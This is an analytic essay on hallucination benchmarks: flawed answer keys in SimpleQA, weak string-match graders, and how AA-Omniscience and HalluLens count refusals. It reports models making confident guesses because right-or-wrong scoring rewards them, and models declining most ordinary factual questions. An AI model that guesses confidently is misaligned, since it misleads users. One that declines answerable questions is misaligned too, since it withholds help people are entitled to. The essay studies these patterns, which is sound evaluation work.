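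This 12% is four times OpenAI's estimate of 3%, partly because of how Haas and colleagues had selected questions. Whenever they had to choose among questions in the earlier steps, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and bad gold answers are likely to be common among those. But this can't explain the whole gap. Apart from the publisher step, the earlier cuts kept about 40% of the questions, so even if they had kept every bad one, an error rate of 3% would have risen only to about 7%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two teams looked for faults. Haas and colleagues searched for conflicting sources, whereas OpenAI noticed a conflict only when the third annotator's answer differed. A question with conflicting sources can still have a correct gold answer, so 12% overestimates the share of wrong answers in the original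 key.

Next, SimpleQA Verified gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. The grader's original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. When asked how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model gave 2,111,532. The gold answer is 2,111,578, so it was marked wrong for being off by 46. The new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Small counts must still match exactly, most medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones get about 5%.

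The ranges remove some absurd errors, but they also make it less clear what counts as correct. The question about the castle asks for the exact number, yet under the new key an answer can be off by 100,000 visitors and still be marked correct. For the length of the Cape Town Cycle Tour in 1989, the gold answer is 105 km, but the new key also accepts 103 km, so a model that confused two years of the race could now be marked correct.

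The cleaning had made the set easier, so Haas and colleagues finally removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly. They also reviewed the remaining questions by hand, corrected dates that were too precise or not precise enough for the question, and repaired source links.

### What the unchanged F-score hides

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 55.1% to 55.6%, but the errors in SimpleQA mattered more than this suggests, because several larger changes cancelled out. Removing duplicates, restricted sources and surplus answer types lowered the score by 1.1 points, resolving conflicts and accepting ranges raised it by 4.4, and removing easy questions lowered it by 2.8. Haas and colleagues also say that the cleaning and the added difficulty balance each other.

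The scores in the table also suggest that roughly 9% of Gemini's marked errors came from the answer key or its excessive precision. Gemini attempted about 99% of the questions in the final set, so its F-score is almost the same as its accuracy. Just before the check for conflicts, it had about 560 answers marked wrong out of 1,218. The scores before and after the check imply that it had been marked right on about 51 of the 145 questions that were then removed. At its accuracy on the other questions, it would have got about 82 of them right. The difference of about 31 is plausibly due to faulty questions or gold answers. The acceptable ranges then changed about 20 more marks from wrong to right, bringing the total to roughly 50 of the 560 marked errors.

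This estimate assumes that the 145 questions would have been about as hard as the others if their sources had agreed. They may well have been harder, since sources are more likely to conflict on obscure facts, in which case the answer key caused fewer of the errors than estimated. Gemini was marked correct on about a third of the questions with conflicting sources, so a faulty question often doesn't lower a model's score, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. The last column of the earlier table is therefore more realistic than the one before it.

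The original set was adequate for comparing models. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models on both versions, and the average score hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both. Four models' scores changed by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o fell 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 fell 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell 4.4, while o4-mini rose 2.9.

GPT-4o's score fell at least partly because its failures, along with those of two other models, were used to decide which questions to keep. TruthfulQA lowered GPT-3's score in the same way. The two Claude models may have fallen because they miss the same questions as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also used in the selection. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was used too, and the newer Gemini models scored about the same on both versions, which weakens this explanation.

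A stable average is much less useful to someone who wants examples of hallucination. To train a probe, a researcher needs to know whether each answer is wrong, and correcting dozens of labels can leave a dataset's average unchanged. *CounterRefine* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still used all 4,326 original questions to test whether a system with search can correct its own first answers. With GPT-5, correct answers rose from 67.3% to 73.1%, a gain too large for a 3% error rate to cast doubt on. But when such a system finds evidence for an answer marked wrong and keeps it, the benchmark cannot show whether the system or the answer key is wrong.

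Haas and colleagues report no audit of their finished set like OpenAI's. They do report that models with search answer nearly every question correctly, which would be impossible if many of the gold answers disagreed with the web. This is reassuring, but the agreement partly results from how they selected the questions. They had used models with search to find conflicts, so the questions on which such models disagreed with the key were the most likely to be removed. Neither this filtering nor the models' high scores would reveal an error that every web page repeats.

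### Scores without search

Models have improved quickly on the cleaned set. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without search and GPT-5 answered 50.9%. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, in a system card that *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises.

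Errors in the answer key matter more for Gemini 3 Pro than they did for GPT-4o, but most errors are still the model's. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer 27.9% of the questions correctly. If 3% of the gold answers in SimpleQA Verified were still wrong, and the model lost a point for each one, they would account for about 11% of those failures. A model that answered every question correctly would then score about 97%. To score higher, a model would have to give some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen the key in training. Leakage is already a concern at lower scores. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the test, lists Qwen3-Max-Instruct as probably contaminated.

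Scores from different testers are hard to compare because models differ so much in how often they decline to answer. When Epoch AI asked the questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for being wrong and that they should give their "single best guess". Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The change makes sense for Epoch AI, which reports only the share of correct answers, since a model that declines may still know the answer. But many of the wrong answers it now records are guesses that the prompt asked for, so they are poor evidence of what the model would have said without that instruction.

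How often a model declines to answer also varies between versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

Declining can also increase the share of a model's marked errors that come from bad gold answers. A model that declines when it is unsure avoids many real errors, but it still answers questions where it is confident and right and the key is wrong. If a model answered only when it knew the truth, it would make no real errors, and every answer marked incorrect would come from a flaw in the question, the key or the grader.

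## Re-marking studies: when the grader is wrong

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader can mark correct answers wrong. SimpleQA uses a language model to grade answers, but many hallucination studies use simpler rules that compare words. Several teams have tested these rules by having people re-mark the same answers. In two of the studies below, most of the answers that strict string matching had counted as errors were correct.

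### Three answers under four graders

Exact match can require the whole answer to match the gold answer (the strict form) or only to include it (the loose form, often called containment).

ROUGE, a family of scores originally for judging summaries, measures overlap instead. The version common in hallucination research, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. If that series has L words, the answer has m and the gold answer has n, the score is

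2L / (m + n)

Researchers choose a score threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5, and count any answer below it as a hallucination. A model grader, like the one in SimpleQA, labels answers without a scoring formula.

The table applies these graders to three invented answers to the El Alamein question, whose gold answer is "Egypt".

| Answer | Strict exact match | Containment | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | Model grader |
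|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Misr" (correct, differently worded) | Reject | Reject | 0.0, reject | Should accept |
| "The Battle of El Alamein took place in Egypt" (correct, over-long) | Reject | Accept | 0.2, reject | Should accept |
| "Egypt and Libya" (partly correct) | Reject | Accept | 0.5, accept | Depends on its instructions |

ROUGE-L gives the partly correct answer a higher score than either of the correct ones. When the gold answer is a single word, any answer of six words or more scores below 0.3, even if it is correct. When the gold answer is long, an answer that contains an error can still score high. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. An answer that replaces Henry VIII with James I, a Stuart, scores 0.82.

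### What people found when they marked the answers again

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 1,490 different answers that 12 systems gave to 301 questions from the short-answer version of Natural Questions. Ten of the systems searched documents. The other two were closed-book versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, one with 64 solved examples in its prompt and one with none. Two people marked every answer with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a gold answer. A third person settled their 202 disagreements.

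| System | Correct by strict exact match | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR (with search) | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² (with search) | 53.2% | 73.1% |

The two closed-book versions of InstructGPT ranked last under exact match, but one of them ranked first when people graded the answers. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to answer in long statements, which exact match almost always rejects. Judging by the figures, about two thirds of each version's answers that exact match marked wrong were correct.

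Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) gave the gold answer in different words. Another 20.6% answered questions with several possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the gold answer. About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong gold answers. So up to about a third of these rejections came from the questions or the answer key, and a better grader using the same key might not have fixed them.

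The human marks are also debatable. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson. Kamalloo and colleagues mark this wrong because he won in 1976, but the award was for a film released in 1975.

Exact match underestimates models more on some datasets than on others. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVOUNA, a collection of human-marked answers. In that study, GPT-4 scored 61.8% on Natural Questions by string matching and 80.3% by human marking. The two scores were much closer on TriviaQA, at 82.1% and 86.8%, probably because TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer.

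Newer models have the same problem. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a small Qwen model to questions from three datasets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Human annotators judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect. Strict exact match accepted none of the incorrect answers but rejected 48 of the correct ones, so 48 of the 74 answers it marked wrong (65%) were right. Containment, a looser rule, accepted two incorrect answers and rejected 19 correct ones, so 19 of the 43 answers it marked wrong (44%) were right.

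Forty answers are also too few to establish that mistakes are rare. One mistake in 40 is a rate of 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 13%. Simhi and colleagues trained probes on up to 1,000 examples of each label, so 1,000 supposed hallucinations could include anywhere from almost none to about 130 correct answers. Finding ten correct answers among 400 would have given the same rate but an upper limit below 5%.

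### How bad labels reward the wrong detector

Researchers use these labels to evaluate hallucination detectors, and the result depends on both how many answers are mislabeled and which ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

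Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and half the answers in each group are long. A detector that predicts errors from length alone has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Now suppose the grader rejects the 40 wrong answers but also the 30 long answers that are right. Against these labels, the length detector gets 0.86, while a detector that correctly identifies every wrong answer gets 0.79. If only half of the 30 wrongly rejected answers had been long, the accurate detector would still get 0.79, but the length detector would get 0.5.

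Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove the general result that label errors unrelated to a detector's scores make the measurement noisier and can pull it towards 0.5, but don't systematically favour any detector, whereas errors correlated with the scores do. In their experiments with four models and four datasets, measuring answer length was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap, but came last when they came from model graders.

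Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much the measured performance of well-known hallucination detectors depends on the labeling method. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD. They labeled each answer once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no solved examples.

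| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, model-grader labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, model-grader labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy (uncertainty over several sampled answers, adjusted for length) | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
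| Eigenscore (how much their internal representations differ) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Perplexity's score fell most on Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the change by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The detector still lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. For Llama, however, three of the four detectors in the table did slightly better with the new labels, so ROUGE labels do not always inflate a detector's score.

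GPT-4o-mini's labels can also be wrong. Three annotators marked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's. The researchers chose a sample with many answers on which GPT-4o-mini and ROUGE disagreed, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary answers.

Answer length did well even with the model grader's labels. With five solved examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, better than every detector in the study except semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama it gave 0.721, compared with 0.784 for perplexity, the best detector. These results conflict with those of Santilli and colleagues, who found that length came last under model graders. This may be partly because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. A refusal is often longer than a name or a date, so length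 could separate refusals from correct answers without detecting any false statement.

They also tested the effect of length directly by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers without changing any facts. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Bad labels can also make a system too cautious. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. Because so many right answers were counted as errors, rules that lowered the model's confidence scored better. In a system that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more right answers for every 100 questions answered, and only 8 more wrong ones. When they repeated the experiment with 255 new questions, the difference in the overall accuracy of the confidence estimates was much smaller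 and could have been due to chance.

### How reliable model graders are

Feng and colleagues also compared graders on a new sample of EVOUNA answers. Annotators looked up the facts and judged 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect. The table shows average credit because some graders give scores between 0 and 1, with answers weighted to represent the larger sample they came from.

| Grader | Credit lost by correct answers | Credit gained by incorrect answers |
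|---|---|---|
| Strict exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Containment | 28% | 6% |
| Model grader with gold answers | 20% | 3% |
| Model grader with gold answers and evidence from Wikipedia | 8% | 7% |

A model grader that sees only the gold answers will often reject a correct answer that the key omits, and so will people who mark by the same key. EVOUNA's original annotators judged whether answers agreed with the gold answers, and Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in their sample were factually correct. Giving a model grader evidence from Wikipedia helped mainly with these answers. On answers that EVOUNA had marked correct, the simpler grader without this evidence was more accurate.

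Partly correct answers are harder to grade than plainly wrong ones. Thakur and colleagues compared model graders with people on 400 TriviaQA questions. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that people had rejected as incomplete. Llama-3 70B rejected 23% of the incomplete answers. Some of this disagreement is about how complete an answer must be. One of their examples of an incomplete answer lists the Tudors as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", which many readers would accept.

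Answers that say too much cause similar disagreements. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, asked models questions about supplied texts, including what profession two men shared. The gold answer was "actor", but one model listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer. The human annotator rejected the list and the model grader accepted it. Across all question types, the best model grader's marks correlated at 0.85 with human marks, compared with 0.22 for exact match. For questions about jobs, the grader's correlation was only 0.35.

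A model grader may also ignore the gold answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced gold answers with false ones and told 13 graders to mark by the new key. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the key fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on each of the four datasets. This gives some reason to doubt that stronger models may make the problem worse, as *Task Matters* (2025) suggests. Ignoring the gold answer produces a better label if the key is wrong and the grader is right. But a grader that has learned a falsehood may reject a correct answer that matches the key.

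Graders might also favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found this preference, including one in which graders scored responses against a rubric. There is less evidence of it when graders check short answers against a gold answer. Ho and colleagues counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other graders rejected it. Among answers that had failed exact match, this happened for 5.8% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and less than 1% of those from three other models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge relevant to early literacy, found that its three graders showed no meaningful preference for models from their own providers. In English, each pair of graders agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of short answers.

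Two graders agreed on 98.2% of answers in WikiProfile, a dataset for testing whether models can recall facts they have stored. Such high agreement does not show that the marks are right, because graders that rely on the same faulty gold answer can make the same mistake.

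## AA-Omniscience and HalluLens: how guesses and refusals are counted

Even when the answer key and the grader are both right, a benchmark still needs a rule for counting "I don't know". SimpleQA grades such replies separately, but most benchmarks score them the same as wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues argue is one reason models guess. Two benchmarks from 2025, AA-Omniscience and HalluLens, also count refusals separately. Both report a "hallucination rate", but they use different formulas. On the same set of answers, GPT-4o's rate is about the same as a small Llama model's by one formula and ten times as high by the other.

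### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that has a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from answering and none from declining, so it should answer. The same is true at 1%. Kalai and colleagues state that under such marking, declining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If two models know the same facts, and one declines when unsure while the other always guesses, the guesser will get the higher score and also make more false statements.

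Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, which cover subjects such as science, mathematics and software repair. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than an answer that contains some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will help much while benchmarks like these dominate the leaderboards, and they would rather change how the existing ones are scored.

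Models often have occasion to guess, because training text states many facts only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often it is right. Post-training could teach the model to decline such questions, and the scoring argument is meant to explain why it often doesn't.

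### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the rule in the prompt. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Answering pays if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

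With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. With t = 0, wrong answers lose no points, as in ordinary marking.

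Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's engineering entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold in the prompt. Without it, a model can't adjust to the penalty, so cautious models will do best when the penalty is heavy and bolder ones when it is light. If the prompt gives the threshold, a single model can adjust and do well at every threshold. Testers can also check whether it adjusts properly, since a model told to answer only above 90% confidence should get more than 90% of its answers right.

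One objection is that models are poor judges of their own confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their own answers on 38 tasks and found that their stated confidence was too optimistic. Ratings of how much effort a task had taken often predicted failure better, although confidence was among the more informative ratings for questions that depend on recall. A model that reports 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time would answer at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Overconfidence makes the rule harder to follow, but the lost points also give developers a reason to correct it, which ordinary marking does not.

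It is also uncertain how much benchmark scores influence what models do. The 2025 paper bases its case for this influence on a survey of benchmarks and reports no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced hallucination. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that pretraining already penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct next token, so it is unclear what an extra penalty for guessing would mean at that stage. The same reader thinks that such penalties belong in post-training and that the major companies probably use them already. Placing the penalties in post-training fits the theory, which is about that stage, but if companies already use them, developers would be less bound by leaderboards than Kalai and colleagues suppose.

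Under the proposed rule, a model that declines everything scores zero, and it gains by answering whenever its confidence is above the threshold. This addresses another objection, that a model that keeps declining is useless. Choosing the threshold is harder, because a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than faulty code that an automatic test will catch. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the application. They also call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", since it ignores hedged answers and treats all errors as equally bad.

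### AA-Omniscience: questions written by a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark with a penalty of this kind (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes AA-Omniscience's questions, whereas people wrote SimpleQA's. The agent takes a fact from a source that Artificial Analysis considers authoritative, such as official software documentation, and writes a question with a short, exact answer. It then revises or discards questions that are ambiguous or depend on the details of one document. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the agent changed it to ask for the Privy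 Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

An agent can cheaply replace questions that leak into training data or go out of date. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may suit other models in the GPT-5 family. The answer key may also contain errors. The company tested the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, but a question with a wrong gold answer also looks hard, because correct responses are marked wrong, as happened in SimpleQA. People review the questions, but the paper gives no error rate for the gold answers.

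The prompt tells the model to give only the answer, with no explanation, or to make clear that it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to be a forced guess. But the prompt leaves out the size of the penalty, which Kalai and colleagues recommend stating, and gives the model little room to express doubt. A model that is 60% sure has to choose between a bare answer and a refusal, so a wrong answer without a hedge is weak evidence that the model was confident.

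A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the gold answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know but mentions possible answers, the grader should choose "not attempted". TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are stricter about hedged answers.

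Some boundaries between grades are debatable. In one example given to the grader, the question asks for a three-part version number of NumPy, a Python library. The gold answer is 1.5.0 and the model answers "1.5". Under the grading instructions, this answer is "correct but incomplete" but is still marked incorrect, so it counts towards the hallucination rate.

### What the hallucination rate measures

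Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the questions that the model declined. Jackson and colleagues define two scores:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so by the rule above a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, show how far the two scores can diverge.

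| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 30 | 14 | 56 | 16 | 20% | 32% |

Model A's hallucination rate is four and a half times as high as model B's, yet A makes fewer false statements and gives three times as many right answers. The rate measures only how often a model guesses wrong instead of declining when it lacks the right answer, and A nearly always guesses while B usually declines. This is useful to someone who plans to ask about subjects neither model knows well. But A's rate comes from only ten questions, the ten it found hardest, whereas B's comes from 70, many of them probably easier. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If A learned the answer to the one question it had declined, it would have 91 right and 9 wrong, and its hallucination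 rate would rise to 100%.

The launch results show the same effect. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with about 58% of Haiku's, even though GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times as high.

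Only three of the 36 models scored above zero on the index, and Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues note that no model came close to this, since the highest refusal rate was 58%. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the break-even confidence from one half to one third.

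Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and updated questions that were ambiguous or had errors. The methodology does not give the number that had errors. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, and most models score lower on version 1.1 because it has fewer easy questions.

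*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' current results page, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting first, with 79% of answers correct and an index (now called the Net Score) of 67. About 12% of its answers must therefore have been incorrect, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. If 3% of the gold answers were bad, they could account for up to a quarter of those incorrect answers. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. In an older copy of the page, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest rate, 1%. Models this small store far fewer facts than Claude Fable 5.2, so they presumably achieve such low rates by declining to answer almost every question.

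The company also uses the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience can contribute up to 10 points out of 100, and one minus the hallucination rate can contribute up to 5. A model with 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 declined out of 100 gets 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, it gets 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0. The extra correct answer slightly lowers its combined score, although it raises its Net Score from 67 to 68.

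### HalluLens: new questions from Wikipedia

Because Bang and colleagues judge hallucination against the training data, they base their short-answer test on Wikipedia, which most models have probably seen. For each new test set, their program draws 5,000 pages from a collection of about 45,000, with equal numbers from ten difficulty levels. A page's level depends on how central it is in Wikipedia's network of links, a rough substitute for how often its content appears in training data. A language model reads a random section of each page and writes a question, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" In a separate step, a model answers the question from the same section. If the section doesn't contain the answer, the program tries another question.

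Because the questions are new each time, a developer cannot train a model on them in advance. The scores are still stable, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs. Bang and colleagues checked a subset of the gold answers and found 2.8% of them wrong, close to OpenAI's estimate of 3% for SimpleQA. This suggests that a model given a source text can write an answer key about as accurately as SimpleQA's annotators did. Selection is also less likely to have raised the share of wrong gold answers, since Bang and colleagues did not choose questions because a model had answered them incorrectly.

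HalluLens defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's answers that are wrong, leaving out refusals. The last column of the table shows the rate that AA-Omniscience's formula gives for the same results.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | HalluLens's rate | AA-Omniscience's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 9% | 8% | 48% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 32% | 12% | 27% | 17% |
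| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 43% | 45% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 17% | 75% | 81% | 91% |

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o have almost equal hallucination rates under HalluLens's formula, but their rates differ by a factor of ten under AA-Omniscience's. GPT-4o does no better than Mistral-7B under AA-Omniscience's formula, although it gave three times as many right answers. HalluLens's rate is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have just received. It can still make a model that answers only the easiest questions look better than it is, so the share of questions declined needs to be reported with it.

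Bang and colleagues call every refusal in this test a "false refusal" because the answer was in the training data, but that is too strong. A model may have read a page once without storing the fact, and the result on facts that appear only once suggests that this is common. In that case, declining is the honest response. All the models declined questions on obscure subjects at least as often as their makers would presumably want, but some of those refusals were probably correct.

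If the assumption about Wikipedia holds, a wrong answer in this test is unlikely to come from a subject missing from the training data. The model may still have never stored the fact, failed to recall it, or learned a conflicting claim from another page. Grading also adds a few errors, since Llama-3.1-70B was 95.56% accurate when judging whether an answer was a hallucination. It can also mark an answer "unverifiable", which Bang and colleagues count as a hallucination.

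Longer answers are harder to mark. A second HalluLens test asks for at least a paragraph about a Wikipedia subject, splits the reply into claims and checks each against Wikipedia passages. Its verdicts matched human judgements in only 76.8% of cases. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models over several turns of conversation, both with and without search. Comparing the results with and without search can show how much search helps, which a closed-book test cannot. But an error made with search may come from a bad source or a misread page, and an error in a later turn may repeat an earlier one, so neither kind of error is clear evidence of what the model remembers.

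### Questions about things that do not exist

HalluLens also asks about invented things, which requires no gold answer. One request reads "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." No such animal exists, so any description of it is false.

Bang and colleagues produce the names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they create 8,000 names by mixing words from real names and checking that each combination is not in a large database of species or drugs. For businesses, events and products, two language models invent names and a third combines them, then the researchers search the web to check that there are no matches. A grader decides whether each reply treats the thing as real, and the false acceptance rate is the share of replies that do.

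| Model | Real questions declined | Invented things accepted (average) | Mixed names accepted | Model-invented names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 37% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% | 66% | 19% |

A model could get a perfect score by declining everything, so the share of real questions it declines is a necessary check. Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3 Sonnet both declined 57% of the real questions, but Claude accepted invented things about five times as often. Llama was therefore better at telling real subjects from invented ones, a difference that general caution cannot explain.

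All three models accepted mixed names far more often than names that other models had made up. The mixed names contain real parts, which may make them seem familiar and suggest what to write. For example, *lusitanica* appears in real species names and means "from Lusitania", roughly modern Portugal, so a model can produce a plausible habitat from the name alone.

This test rules out more explanations than the other two. It has no gold answer that could be wrong and no stored fact to recall, and the training data is unlikely to contain falsehoods about a name that nobody has used. A few of the mixed names might be real, because the researchers checked them only against the databases. A model might also treat an unfamiliar name as a misspelling and describe the real species it resembles.

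The main remaining explanation is that the model accepted the prompt's premise. Asking for more information about an animal implies that it exists, and a model trained to be helpful may accept this without any stored belief about the animal. Asking "Is there an animal called Penapis lusitanica?" would help distinguish this from a failure to recognise an unfamiliar name. If the model answers no but still describes the animal when asked about it, the first prompt misled it. If it answers yes and also describes the animal, it has failed to recognise that the name is unfamiliar.

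### Are these errors guesses?

Kalai and colleagues explain the errors as guesses but keep the word "hallucination", which the blogger Scott Alexander wants to drop. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the blog ipSpace.net, summarises Alexander's view that models make "shameless guesses" because training rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones. The post adds that "hallucination" was a marketing masterstroke, because people are responsible for shameless guesses but not usually for their hallucinations.

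Some of the evidence supports this view. When Kim and colleagues invited the models to say "I don't know", most of the models' persistent confident errors disappeared. This suggests that the models had been guessing because an answer was expected, since someone who sincerely believed a false answer would have no reason to withdraw it.

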